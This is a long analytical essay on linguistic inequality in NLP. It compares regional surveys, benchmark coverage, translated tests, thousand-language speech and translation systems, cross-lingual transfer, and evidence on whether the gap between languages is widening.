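This result mostly reflects missing tests rather than the models' performance. Only 3 of the 23 languages had data for judging sentences, and the other 20 counted as zero. Even if a model had performed equally well in all three, the coefficient would have been 1 − 3/23, or 0.87. For question answering, 4 of the 23 had data, and the same calculation gives 0.83, the value the study measured. A better model could hardly have lowered these figures without test data for more languages.

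More data now exists for Indian languages. *BhashaSutra* (Kumar, Raj and Saha, 2026) lists more than 200 datasets, including some for Kannada, Odia and Maithili. It also lists a translation collection that covers all 22 of India's scheduled languages. But it reports that Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Bengali and Marathi have several datasets across many tasks, while most dialects, tribal languages and smaller languages still lack large, clean collections.

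### Indonesian and Gorontalo

Indonesia has more than 700 languages, and Aji, Winata and colleagues (2022) call it the second most linguistically diverse country in the world in *One Country, 700+ Languages*. They argue that NLP research suffers from a lack of resources and a lack of awareness of the difficulties such languages present. Gorontalo, which has about a million native speakers on the island of Sulawesi, does not share Indonesian's status as the country's official language.

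Indonesian ranks far above Gorontalo in the available counts. It is in class 3, and Massoud and Ahmadi rank it 11th in the world for resources. Gorontalo is in class 1, and Ranathunga and de Silva found no ACL Anthology paper that mentioned it.

Size explains much of the gap between Indonesian and Gorontalo, because Indonesian has about 250 times as many speakers. Indonesian has 196 datasets, or 0.78 per million speakers. At the same rate, Gorontalo would have about one and Bugis about three. Gorontalo therefore lacks only a little if every speaker counts equally, but it lacks almost everything that Indonesian has if every language counts equally.

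Most Gorontalo speakers probably know Indonesian too, which reduces the harm of neglecting their language. But the survey by Al Kautsar and colleagues suggests that many of them also want tools for Gorontalo.

Javanese has tens of millions of speakers in Indonesia but is not a national official language. In Mohammad's count of paper titles, it appeared in one title, while Basque appeared in 66. The number of speakers cannot explain this difference, since Basque has fewer than a million. Basque is, however, an official language in the Basque Country, where schools and public broadcasters use it. Title searches miss a lot of research, but probably not enough to reverse a difference this large.

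The pattern probably extends beyond Indonesia. Marivate reports that SEACrowd, a collaborative project to gather data for Southeast Asia, covers 36 of the region's roughly 1,300 Indigenous languages.

### Latin America and the Pacific

In Latin America, most of the gap is between languages within the same country. Spanish is one of the seven languages in class 5, and Portuguese also has a good deal of research. Speakers of Nahuatl in Mexico and Quechua in the Andes benefit very little from this work, but a ranking of countries by their main language would still show Mexico and Peru as well served.

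Marivate counts fewer than 25 of the more than 1,000 Indigenous languages of the Americas in NLP benchmarks. The figure covers the United States and Canada as well as Latin America. Including them makes sense because speakers of Cherokee, like speakers of Nahuatl, live in a country where government, most schools and most of the web use a European language.

The data that does exist is often narrow. According to Marivate, early work on low-resource languages relied heavily on texts that were easy to collect, such as religious translations and government proceedings. Scripture contains few of the words that people need at a clinic, which limits a translation system trained on it. Some teams had only one annotator for a language, so nobody could find mistakes by comparing that annotator's work with another's.

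Marivate's comparison of regions gives no figure for the Pacific, although Papua New Guinea alone has more than 800 languages. Joshi and colleagues used Wallisian as an example of class 0. People speak it mainly in Wallis and Futuna, a French territory in the South Pacific, so it is again hard to assign the language to the North or the South.

### Languages that people mostly speak

Alabi and colleagues point out that people speak many African languages far more than they write them. Text-based research serves these languages badly. Pretraining needs a great deal of text, and there is little to collect where people rarely write the language or have no agreed spelling for it. Even if a model learns the language, people must be able to read and type it to use a text tool, and many speakers have learned to read and write only in another language.

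A useful tool therefore has to recognise speech and reply aloud. This adds a stage before the translation or the answer, and a word misrecognised at that stage carries over into the rest, even if the later stages work perfectly. Text also lacks some of what a speech system has to learn. Tibetan spelling, for example, does not show the tones of Lhasa speech.

Speech data is scarce, and much of it is read aloud from text. FLEURS, the most common test of speech recognition for African languages, covers only 21 of them and consists of translated sentences that people read aloud. Reading aloud differs from conversation, so a good score on FLEURS may not mean that a system recognises conversation well. Alabi and colleagues found that few African languages had a speech-recognition dataset of more than 100 hours. Marivate reports that at least 150 of Africa's 2,144 languages now have some speech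 recogniser, but gives no measure of how well these work.

In India, too, speech research favours people who are already well served. *Task-Lens* (2026), a review of 50 Indian speech datasets, reports 16,154 hours of Indian English and 3,981 hours of Hindi. Several other languages have almost none. Most people who speak English can already use text tools, while someone who speaks only Santali and cannot read can use only speech tools. Indian English still deserves attention, because recognisers trained on American voices often transcribe it wrongly.

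A recogniser also has to work for people without internet access. Roy and Roy cite a government survey in which 36.5 percent of people in rural Bangladesh used the internet, compared with 71.4 percent in towns and cities. They recommend tools that run on the device, since a service that depends on a remote computer would exclude most rural Bengali speakers, however well it recognised Bengali.

### Dialects: the case of Tibetan

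About seven million people speak Tibetan, mostly in China, and Joshi and colleagues put it in class 1. *Towards the Roof of the World* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 140 papers on Tibetan from 2004 to September 2026. Of these papers, 87 percent had a first author in China, where public money has supported the field for years. Cao and colleagues present this work as a model for languages of the Global South, but they acknowledge that it depended on steady funding, which most such languages lack. Tibetan's situation is closer to that of a minority language in a rich country than to theirs.

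Tibetans share one written language, but speakers of its three main dialect groups, Ü-Tsang, Kham and Amdo, often cannot understand each other. Only eight of the 140 papers' titles named Lhasa (in the Ü-Tsang area), Amdo or a setting with several dialects, and all eight papers were about speech.

Tools for written Tibetan do not transfer well to speech. One experiment used a program that splits text into words using a dictionary of classical and literary Tibetan. In a transcript of Lhasa speech, the program marked 87 percent of syllable boundaries as word boundaries, while a human annotator marked only 41 percent. The program split many spoken words because it did not recognise them.

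Open recordings of the three Tibetan dialect groups total about 80 to 100 hours, compared with more than 10,000 for Mandarin, which is spoken in the same country. The dialects are also unequally served. The main multi-dialect collection had 30 hours of Lhasa speech and 8.7 hours of Kham when it was released. The best speech recogniser trained on it got 23 percent of characters wrong for Kham, compared with 3 to 5 percent for the other groups.

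Statistics often do not count dialects separately. The Indian census classifies dozens of varieties, including Bhojpuri, as forms of Hindi. Bhojpuri speakers are therefore part of the 691.6 million in the table above, and a new Hindi dataset appears to serve them even if it contains no Bhojpuri. Similarly, a paper on standard Arabic counts as research on a language of Morocco, although Moroccans speak a very different form of Arabic at home.

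Research also overlooks the national varieties of colonial languages. Alabi and colleagues found several datasets of African-accented English. They found a few papers on African French and Portuguese, but no new datasets for either.

Many people also mix languages within a sentence. Only 5.5 percent of the African papers dealt with this, mostly for North African Arabic and South African languages. Kumar and colleagues describe such mixing as pervasive in India but note that research on it still centres on detecting sentiment and hate speech.

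### Missing tasks

A language can have many papers and still lack most of the tools its speakers would use. The most common category in the African survey was language understanding, followed by translation. About 45 percent of the language-understanding papers dealt with sentiment analysis. Only 24 of the 734 papers dealt with ethics, bias or fairness, 23 with applications in areas such as health, farming and banking, and 19 with how models reach their results. Summarisation and other kinds of text generation were among the least studied tasks. *The Rise of AfricaNLP*, which covers a longer period, includes only six papers on reasoning and four that combine images with text.

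The papers on Tibetan have similar gaps. Cao and colleagues sorted them into the 29 research areas that the main conferences use. Four areas had no papers: dialogue, ethics and bias, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and programming code. Summarisation had three papers and medicine had one. No researchers on the 140 papers asked Tibetan speakers what they needed.

The difficulty of getting data explains much of this. Kumar and colleagues suggest that sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection are well supplied with data in India because social media posts are easy to collect. Labels for classification tasks are also easy to reuse across languages. If an English sentence has been labelled as being about sport, its Hausa translation can keep the label. Alabi and colleagues found that 106 of the 350 papers that created datasets did so through translation. Translation can't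 produce a natural Hausa conversation, or a question that only a Hausa speaker would think of asking.

Researchers' priorities may differ from speakers'. The Indonesians in the survey by Al Kautsar and colleagues ranked information search as the most important technology. Alabi and colleagues describe search as one of the less common areas of research on African languages, and the main multilingual datasets for it cover one, two and four African languages. The Indonesians' answers don't show what Africans want, but it would be surprising if Africans cared much more about sentiment analysis, which mainly interests companies and researchers who study public opinion.

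### Why the regional surveys cannot be added together

The surveys differ too much in what they count for their totals to show, for example, that Tibetan has a fifth as many papers as all of Africa.

| Survey | Region | Period | What it counts | When a language counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabi and colleagues | Africa | 2019–2024 | 734 papers | Whenever a paper covers it, even among hundreds |
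| *The Rise of AfricaNLP* | Africa | 2005–2025 | 1,902 papers | When a paper's title or abstract points to African languages |
| Kumar and colleagues | India | No fixed period | Datasets, benchmarks, models and tools | When a resource covers that language only |
| Cao and colleagues | Tibetan | 2004–2026 | 140 papers | When Tibetan is a main subject of the paper |

Surveys differ in how they count multilingual work. If a new model covered 200 languages, including Hausa, Hindi and Tibetan, Alabi and colleagues would add one to their count for Hausa. Kumar and colleagues would leave their count for Hindi unchanged, because they put resources that cover several Indian languages into a single "Indic" group. Cao and colleagues would exclude a paper on the model unless Tibetan was one of its main subjects.

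The searches differ as well. The two African surveys overlap in region and period, but *The Rise of AfricaNLP* searched for 517 language names and Alabi and colleagues for 53. A paper on a small language could easily appear in only one of them if its title and abstract do not mention Africa or a country. Cao and colleagues considered only papers in English, which excludes everything Tibetan researchers have published in Chinese or Tibetan. Only 37 of their 140 papers were in the ACL Anthology, so a survey limited to the Anthology would have missed 74 percent of them.

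Comparisons within one survey are much safer than comparisons between surveys, because the same rules apply to every language and task. Tsonga does get more attention than expected for its size, and Tibetan does have more papers on speech than on summarisation. Patterns that appear in several surveys despite their different methods are also worth taking seriously, such as the scarcity of work on bias in both African languages and Tibetan. Ranking whole regions would require one search and one counting rule for all of them.

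## Languages covered in name and languages covered well

Alabi and colleagues counted 2,271 African languages and dialects, but coverage looks much smaller if it requires tests of several abilities or a working model. Marivate reports that *AfroBench* (2023), one of the broadest test suites for the continent, covers 64 African languages, and that a language model built for the region covers 20.

A language has nominal coverage if a dataset, benchmark or model includes it, whatever the quality. Such a language may have dozens of tests of different abilities, or a single test that nobody has repeated.

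### Many languages, few tests

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audits 51 multilingual benchmarks. Because 22 of these combine several sources or reuse older datasets, the researchers split the benchmarks into 242 separate datasets and counted each dataset-language pair once. A language model extracted the details from the papers, and people checked them.

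The datasets cover 219 languages. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets, while 36 percent of the languages appear in only one. If that one dataset contains bad translations, or if its answers have leaked into a model's training data, researchers have no result from another dataset that could reveal the problem.

Counting languages alone makes much of the Global South look well served. Sub-Saharan Africa has 62 languages in the datasets, more than Europe (45) or South Asia (43). The Americas have 14, and Oceania has only 2 of its more than 1,400 living languages. About 65 percent of the languages belong to resource classes 0 and 1, the two with the least data.

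Coverage looks very different when measured by the number of tasks tested. Uppadhyay and colleagues sorted the tests into 15 kinds, such as translation, question answering, mathematics and safety. Class 5 languages have a median of 14 kinds, while the 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 typically have one to three. In class 0, 29 percent of dataset-language pairs test translation and 25 percent test sentiment analysis or other classification. Coding, following instructions and safety account for about 1 percent each.

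Only about 25 pairs in the collection test safety, nearly all for languages with more data. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which is not among the 51 benchmarks, starts to fill this gap for African languages by testing safety filters, the programs that screen a chatbot's conversations for harmful content. Every family of filters did best in English, where the top score was 98.6 out of 100, and good English results did not carry over to the African languages.

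The audit's results depend on which benchmarks the researchers chose. About 15 of the 51 cover only Indian languages, which probably helps explain why Hindi ranks so high. The list also omits Taxi-1500, which includes 420 African languages, so well over 219 languages have some kind of test. But Taxi-1500 only tests sorting Bible verses by topic, and including it would make the coverage look even thinner by adding hundreds of languages with one test each.

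Developers also publish few results from the tests that exist. Uppadhyay and colleagues read the documents for 23 models released between 2024 and 2026 and found that developers reported no multilingual benchmark for 35 percent of the models. Each of the three most popular benchmarks appeared in the documents for only four models. Developers reported safety tests in languages other than English for just four models. Companies may well test more than they publish, but outsiders often cannot check a claim that a model supports a given language.

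### What translation from English does to a test

Of the dataset-language pairs in the audit, 56 percent came from translating an English test, 36 percent from writing one in the language itself, and 8 percent from partial adaptation. Translated datasets make up only 35 percent of all datasets, but each tends to cover more languages. Class 0 languages depend on translation most. Only about 20 percent of pairs in that class contain original material, compared with about 40 percent in class 5.

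A translated test can penalise a correct answer. The English sentence "Are you coming?" has different Amharic translations for a man, a woman, a group and a person who is owed respect, but the English doesn't show which is meant. If the translator chooses the masculine form and a system produces the feminine, the system loses points for a good translation. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe this problem with the English "you" in *Omnilingual MT*, a paper on a translation system from Meta. They gave their translators whole paragraphs, with notes on who was speaking and in what tone.

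A translated test also keeps the subject matter of the English original. A quiz translated into Hausa may include questions about American states or the rules of baseball. A model can answer these by combining basic Hausa with facts learned from English text. A good score then shows that the model can interpret the questions, but not that it has learned anything about the crops, school exams or laws of northern Nigeria.

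The model may also have seen the English test, with the answers, during training. Earlier research found that this raises scores on translations too. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for such leaks by having a language model write nine paraphrases of each question and comparing seven models' results on the original and the paraphrases. A model that has memorised a question tends to do better on the original wording.

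For MGSM, a set of translated school mathematics problems, 45.5 percent of model-language combinations showed signs of a leak. The figure was 21.0 percent for AfriMGSM, the African version, and close to zero for several newer benchmarks. But the method may miss leaks in languages with little data, because it needs accurate paraphrases and language models are worse at writing them in those languages.

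An important advantage of translated tests is that every language gets the same questions. If a model scores 90 in English and 70 in Hausa on the same questions, it is probably worse in Hausa. If each language has its own questions, the Hausa set may just be harder. Translated tests are therefore useful for comparing languages, but tests originally written in a language are better for finding out whether a system meets its speakers' needs.

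### Samples called "typologically diverse"

Nobody can test every method on thousands of languages, so researchers often choose a sample and describe it as "typologically diverse". Typology is the classification of languages by their structure, and the phrase implies that the results should hold for many other languages. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2024) found 110 papers that claimed typological diversity in the title or abstract.

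Four of the 110 papers did not name their languages. The others used a median of 11. English appeared in 63 papers, German in 60, Russian in 58 and Finnish in 57, but no language from the Americas appeared in more than ten. The papers used 315 languages altogether, about half of them only once.

Many papers gave no justification for claiming that their language samples were diverse, and no common standard exists. Ploeger and colleagues therefore measured how much the sentence structures in each sample differed, on a scale where Danish and Norwegian are 0.22 apart and Danish and Japanese 0.69. The least diverse sample consisted of English, French and Spanish, and the most diverse of North Sámi, Galician and Kazakh. Adding languages did not necessarily make a sample more diverse, because researchers tend to add languages that already have datasets, and these are often similar to each other.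 One dataset of 25 languages included Swedish, Danish and Norwegian as well as English, German and Dutch.

An unbalanced sample of languages can distort an average score. XTREME-R, a popular test suite, consists mostly of languages that add grammatical endings to words. It has none that rely strongly on prefixes, although prefixes are important in many Bantu languages of Africa. In one task, which involves finding a sentence's translation in a large collection, the multilingual model XLM-R averaged 77 across 41 languages. It scored 82 on the 28 languages that rely strongly on endings, but 31 on the only one with a mild preference for prefixes. When Ploeger and colleagues gave each type of language equal weight, the average fell to about 65.

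The lower figure is not necessarily a better estimate, since it gives a single language as much weight as 28 others. Reweighting made little difference in some tasks and raised the score in a few. But it shows that an average over "diverse" languages can depend heavily on which ones the researchers included.

### Systems for more than a thousand languages

A single system can greatly increase the number of languages covered in name. In 2022 Meta released No Language Left Behind (NLLB-200), a translation system for about 200 languages, along with the FLORES-200 benchmark. It has since released two systems that Meta says each cover more than 1,600 languages: a speech recogniser, which Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues described in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), and a translation system by Alastruey and colleagues.

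| System | Languages claimed | Training data | Quality for languages with little data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (2022) | About 200 | About 500 million sentences, by a later reconstruction | "Passable" translation into English from 221 of 1,560 languages tested |
| Omnilingual ASR (2025) | Over 1,600 | 120,710 hours of transcribed speech and 4.3 million hours without transcripts | Fewer than 10 errors per 100 characters in 195 of 546 languages with under 10 hours of transcribed speech |
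| Omnilingual MT (2026) | Over 1,600 | Bible translations in about 1,600 languages, web text in over 2,000 and smaller collections | "Passable" translation into English from 440 of 1,560 languages tested |

The speech recogniser is the first for more than 500 of its languages. Much of its data already existed, but Keren and colleagues paid for new recordings in 348 languages, aiming for ten speakers and ten hours in each. They measured quality by the character error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra characters per hundred. The rate was 10 or less in 78 percent of 1,570 languages.

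Among these were 280 languages of the Atlantic-Congo family, which includes Yoruba, Swahili and Zulu, so the number of African languages with some speech recogniser is now well above the minimum of 150 that Marivate gives. But a character error rate of 10 percent is not especially good. If the errors fell at random, about 40 percent of five-letter words would contain at least one. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share is probably lower, but someone would still have to correct the text.

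About 95 percent of the languages with more than ten hours of transcribed speech had an error rate below 10, but only 36 percent of those with less did. Part of this gap may come from the kind of recordings used rather than the amount. For many of the languages with 10 to 50 hours, the data probably came from religious texts read aloud by a few people, and the researchers tested the system on similar readings. One version of the system had an error rate of 2.9 on a collection of such readings and 20.3 on the new recordings, in which people spoke freely. The two collections contain different languages, so the comparison is rough, but the system probably does much worse in conversation than the 78 percent figure suggests.

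Alastruey and colleagues scored translation on a scale from 1 to 5. They call a score of 2.5 "passable", which means roughly that a system conveys the main meaning of most sentences, and 3.5 "good". When translating into English, the new system was at least passable for 440 languages, twice as many as NLLB-200, but both systems were good for only about 130.

These figures are estimates from an automatic measure, and the test text was the Gospel of John. The system was trained on other parts of the Bible, so it may do worse on everyday subjects. Translation from English into these languages is harder to judge, because no automatic measure could determine whether the results were grammatical or natural. The system did better than near-random output for about 1,200 languages, compared with 300 to 400 for competing systems.

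People also rated translations between 57 pairs of languages. The new system averaged 3.38, and the strongest competing system averaged 2.67. Both failed almost completely in three cases, including Spanish into Tzotzil and Purepecha into Spanish. Tzotzil and Purepecha are Indigenous languages of Mexico.

The same project's offensive-language detector is perhaps the clearest example of coverage in name only. It covers 1,600 languages, but the researchers had labelled data to test it in only 30, and they acknowledge that its performance in the rest is unknown.

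Rough systems can still be useful. Keren and colleagues point out that even a modest speech recogniser can make an archive of recordings searchable for the first time. But listing a language as supported does not mean that the work on it is finished.

### Can transfer replace research on each language?

Large models can do useful things in languages nobody specifically designed them for. If they learn small languages by transfer, research on each one may be unnecessary, and the best way to help speakers of Gorontalo may be to improve general models and wait.

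There is good evidence for part of this argument. Keren and colleagues removed 32 languages, including German, from their system's training data and then tested how well it transcribed them. Given ten transcribed examples of the language, the system had an error rate of 14.4, compared with 26.3 for the best version without examples. However, plenty of data exists for half of these languages, and some probably had close relatives that remained in the training data. Alastruey and colleagues also found good translation from some languages with fewer than 1,000 translated sentences, but they suspect that these languages closely resemble others with more data.

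General models can beat models made for a region. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) tests factual knowledge in English and Indian languages. Gemma 4 31B, a general model from Google, beat Sarvam 30B, an Indian model of similar size, in every language. Its lead in the Indian languages ranged from 17 to 28 points and was largest in Hindi. Another Gemma model graded the answers, which may have helped Gemma 4, but probably not enough to explain the whole lead.

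*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) similarly found that models with extra training on African languages were worse at tutoring than the general models they came from. The extra training included code and mathematics, so it may not have suited the task of teaching African languages to English speakers.

These results are evidence against the assumption that every region needs its own model. The general models may have learned Hindi from a large amount of Hindi text rather than by transfer from other languages, and outsiders usually cannot tell which. The audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues found that developers disclosed how much training data was in each language for none of the eight closed models and only nine of the 15 open-weight ones.

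Similarity between languages still seems to matter for transfer. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models on science and mathematics questions with pictures, in English and six Indian languages. All eight lost more accuracy in Dravidian languages, such as Kannada, than in Indo-Aryan languages, such as Bengali, which are distantly related to English. The difference was 13.2 points for a model whose officially supported languages include Hindi but no Dravidian language, and only 0.1 points for Gemma 3 27B.

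Alastruey and colleagues came closer to testing the argument directly. They took 20 languages that their system handled badly, including Wolof, Yoruba and Bambara, and translated into them from English. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with a human translation:

| Model | Without extra help | With data for these languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, a general model | 9.4 | 20.1 |
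| The same model after training on over a thousand languages | 24.1 | 29.3 |

In the second column, the researchers trained the models further on translations in the chosen languages and supplied similar examples with each new sentence. Broad training helped more than these targeted additions, which supports the case for large multilingual systems. But targeted data improved even the broadly trained model by five points. The broad training also included text in these languages, so its benefit was not purely transfer from other languages, and much of that text exists only because someone collected or translated it.

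Targeted training can also improve speech models. *AfriVox* (2026) found that these models perform much better on some of the African languages they officially support than on others. In the same study, further training on three Nigerian languages reduced an existing model's word errors by up to 54 percent.

### Recent results for African and South Asian languages

Early tests of large language models found large gaps between languages. *IrokoBench* uses questions that people translated from English into 17 African languages. In its original results, according to The Decoder, models did about 45 percent worse on average in these languages than in well-supplied ones such as English. The best open model reached only 63 percent of GPT-4o's score. On *AfroBench*, which covers a wider range of tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59 percent across 64 languages, according to Marivate. These models date from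 2024.

Some of the gaps have since nearly closed. In tests by Azime and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 sorted text by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. In the first version of IndicQuest, every model did better in English than in any Indian language. In the second, English no longer always scored highest, but most Indian languages still trailed it.

Models also do very well at mathematics in Indian languages. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) tested open-weight models on Indian-language versions of two English sets of competition problems. The best scores were 97.8 percent on one set and 95.3 percent on the other, where a model had four attempts at each problem. Scores this high leave little room for a gap with English. But mathematics depends less on language than most tasks do, since much of each problem is numbers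 and symbols.

Gaps remain in tasks that depend more on details of language or local knowledge:

| Task and languages | Model | English | Average of the other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims, ten African languages | GPT-5.2 | 97.5 | 81.9 | 15.6 |
| Checking claims, ten African languages | Gemma 3 12B | 82.6 | 52.3 | 30.3 |
| Querying databases, five Indian languages | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.8 | 44.3 | 6.5 |
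| Querying databases, five Indian languages | Gemma 3 27B | – | – | 18.6 |

The first two rows come from *AfrIFact* (2026), in which models judge claims about culture and news using supplied evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 89.7 in Amharic, 79.2 in Wolof and 71.2 in Swahili, even though Swahili has far more research and data than Wolof. The claims may therefore have been harder in some languages than in others, and this could also explain part of the gap with English.

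The last two rows come from *IndicDBBench* (2026), which gives models questions in languages such as Tamil and has them write code to find the answers in a database. GPT-5.6 Luna got about 13 percent fewer answers right in the Indian languages than in English. Sarvam 105B, an open model trained for Indian languages, had a similar gap of 7.0 points. Neither a large company's resources nor specialised training had removed the gap.

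Producing text in an African language is harder for language models than understanding it. Azime and colleagues found that even Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse at translating into African languages than at other tasks.

Performance on speech varies widely between models. *Why models can’t answer if the question is about Africa in an African language*, an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, reports that Gemini identified the spoken language correctly 96 percent of the time, while two open-weight Qwen models did so 2 and 4 percent of the time. The open-weight models' transcripts had between 85 and more than 100 errors per 100 words, which makes them useless. A developer who can't afford a commercial model, or who needs one that runs offline, may therefore have no usable option.

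Languages also differ in how much they cost to process, which test scores do not show. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compares how many tokens different models need for the same text. Llama 3.1 needed 9.7 times as many for Amharic as for English, while Gemma 4 needed only 2.5 times as many. One of OpenAI's more recent tokenizers still needed 7.4 times as many. For Zulu, the two models were closer, at 2.9 times for Llama 3.1 and 2.6 times for Gemma 4. The extra tokens raise the price and fill the model's context window sooner. Transfer from other languages will not solve this, because a developer has to design the tokenizer with Amharic or Zulu in mind.

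Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so some of the gaps may already be smaller. But most of the languages tested, such as Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu in the database test, have millions of speakers and a fair amount of existing research. Researchers couldn't make a similar comparison for a language with only one dataset, so the best evidence for transfer between languages comes from the languages that depend on it least.

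## Whether the gap is closing

Most counts of papers, datasets and models describe a single moment, so they cannot show whether smaller languages are catching up. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) tracked models and datasets on Hugging Face from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that the divides between languages are "widening exponentially rather than narrowing". CHIA (2026), the Cambridge research centre with which Occhini is affiliated, also announced that the gap was widening. Whether this is correct depends on how the gap is defined.

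### Coverage, distance and shares

"Closing the gap" can mean that more languages have at least one model, that the difference in numbers between English and other languages shrinks, or that the languages' shares of all models become more equal. Suppose that a website has 1,000 models and that there are only four languages in the world. The last three columns show different ways in which the numbers could develop:

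| | Start | All grow at the same rate | Small languages catch up | English pulls ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 9,899 |
| Language B | 90 | 900 | 400 | 90 |
| Language C | 10 | 100 | 150 | 10 |
| Language D | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| Languages with a model | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| English minus C | 890 | 8,900 | 1,650 | 9,889 |
| Share of English | 90% | 90% | 75% | 99% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

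English's lead over language C in number of models grows in every case, even when C goes from 10 models to 150 and English loses share. A growing lead therefore does not prove that shares are becoming less equal. Coverage can also be misleading, because D gets its first model even in the case where English ends up with 99 percent of the total.

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the models are divided among all four languages. The calculation orders the languages from the fewest models to the most, then plots the share of all models that the first language has, then the first two together, and so on. If every language had the same number, the plot would be a straight diagonal line. The coefficient is the area between that diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal. With four languages it cannot exceed 0.75, so 0.74 is close to the maximum.

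The result depends on which languages the calculation includes, as with the Indian languages that had no test data. Leaving out language D would lower the starting value from 0.70 to 0.59 with the same set of models.

### Coverage has grown quickly

Almost every language now appears somewhere on Hugging Face. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) counted 7,934 languages in the 57,484 datasets there that had language labels in December 2025. That is more than the number of living languages, probably because the standard codes also include extinct and constructed ones. But 96 percent of the languages appeared only in multilingual datasets. Of the 306 that had a dataset of their own, 97 had only one.

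Chatbots have also added languages quickly. Occhini and colleagues added up the speakers of every language that at least one conversational model supported, and compared the growth of this total with the spread of mobile phones, personal computers and electric vehicles. Those products followed the usual S-shaped curve of a slow start, rapid growth and then saturation, but the total for language models grew rapidly almost from the start.

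The comparison is uneven, however, because people count toward the phone figures only when they have a phone, while all Bengali speakers count as soon as one model supports Bengali, whether or not they use it. Anyone who speaks two supported languages also counts twice. The fast start came mainly from companies training one model on many languages at once.

### Models per language

For the longer comparison, Occhini and colleagues used 6,003 languages with a known location and at least one documented word. The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, supplied copies of Hugging Face's list of languages from December of each year. They ranked the languages by their number of models and found that the counts roughly follow a power law:

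x(k) = C ÷ k^α

Here x(k) is the number of models for the language at rank k, C is a constant, and the exponent α (alpha) determines how fast the numbers fall. If α is 1, the second language has half as many models as the first, and the tenth has a tenth as many. This special case is known as Zipf's law. On a graph with logarithmic scales, any power law is a straight line.

Two lines fitted the number of models per language better than one. The exponent α was 0.89 for the top languages and 1.69 beyond about rank 116, the position of Maithili. The number of models therefore falls by 46 percent from rank 50 to rank 100, and by 69 percent from rank 200 to rank 400.

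Nearly all the languages above the break are official languages of a state or an international body. Occhini and colleagues therefore interpret the break as the point where institutional support ends. This is plausible, but they compared their two-line fit only with a single straight line. A gradual curve might fit just as well, and then Maithili's position would have no special significance.

English had about ten times as many models as the line predicted. The Gini coefficient was 0.910 for all models and 0.966 for only those models and datasets labelled with a single language. Multilingual models make the distribution look more equal, much as multilingual papers raise the entropy of a conference.

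Occhini and colleagues also searched 7,417 ACL Anthology papers on datasets and benchmarks. The chance that a language had any benchmark fell below one half at rank 196. The concentration is therefore not just a result of how people use Hugging Face, although this search, too, describes the present rather than a trend.

### Speakers and models

Among 1,732 languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained only about 30 percent of the variation in the number of models (R² = 0.304, on logarithmic scales). A language with ten times as many speakers typically had about twice as many models. Leaving out the 20 most widely spoken languages made little difference.

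A weak link between the attention a language gets and its number of speakers is not in itself unfair, because one good model can serve any number of people. In Blasi and colleagues' formula for demand, the trend corresponds to a τ of about 0.3, on a scale from 0, which treats all languages equally, to 1, which treats all speakers equally. Large departures from the trend for individual languages are harder to justify.

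Occhini and colleagues found 10 models for Nigerian Pidgin, which has about 85 million speakers by their count, and 10 for Wu Chinese, which has about 80 million. Chittagonian, in Bangladesh, has about 13 million speakers and one model. Any one of these cases could be due to chance, since the cutoff for an outlier was a 5 percent probability and chance alone would put about 87 of the 1,732 languages that far below the trend. But chance would not explain why the large languages below the trend are mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East.

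Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. If both languages followed the trend line, Igbo would have nearly five times as many as Breton. Much of both totals may come from the same multilingual models, which would make the counts similar even if nobody had worked specifically on either language. Igbo speakers still have no more models to choose from than Breton speakers do.

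Most of the languages with unexpectedly many models are European. They include Finnish, Ingrian and three Sámi languages, whose surplus of models Occhini and colleagues attribute to the European Union's support for minority languages. Latin, Ancient Greek and Old English, which many scholars study and whose texts are free of copyright, also have a surplus. A Latin model is useful to historians, but Latin has no native speakers who need one for everyday tasks.

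The divide does not simply follow national wealth. In Nigeria, 14.7 percent of languages have at least one model, compared with 14 percent in the United States and 6.8 percent in Australia. These percentages count languages, not speakers, so they do not mean that Nigerians are better served. Most Americans and Australians speak English, and the languages without models in their countries are mostly spoken by small communities.

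### Evidence that inequality has grown

The absolute gap has clearly widened. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages at the bottom, such as Kuanyama in Namibia and Angola or Wolaytta in Ethiopia, gained about four on average. But each language's share of the total could still have stayed the same. If a language goes from four models to eight, English must also double its total to keep the same ratio between them.

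The paper's evidence on shares is much weaker. Occhini and colleagues tested the idea that the rich get richer by checking whether the number of models falls as the rank number rises. They had ranked the languages from most models to fewest, so the number had to fall. The test confirms that the distribution is unequal, but not that it has become more unequal. They also report the Gini coefficient for only one point in time and give no yearly shares.

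The scatter of languages around a Zipf line with an exponent of 1 showed no steady trend between 2020 and 2024. For models, it rose from 0.417 in 2020 to 1.130 in 2023, then fell to 0.668 in 2024. For datasets, it rose from 0.365 to 0.801 and then fell to 0.133 over the same years. These figures do not measure inequality, because a distribution can depart from Zipf's law by being either more or less equal.

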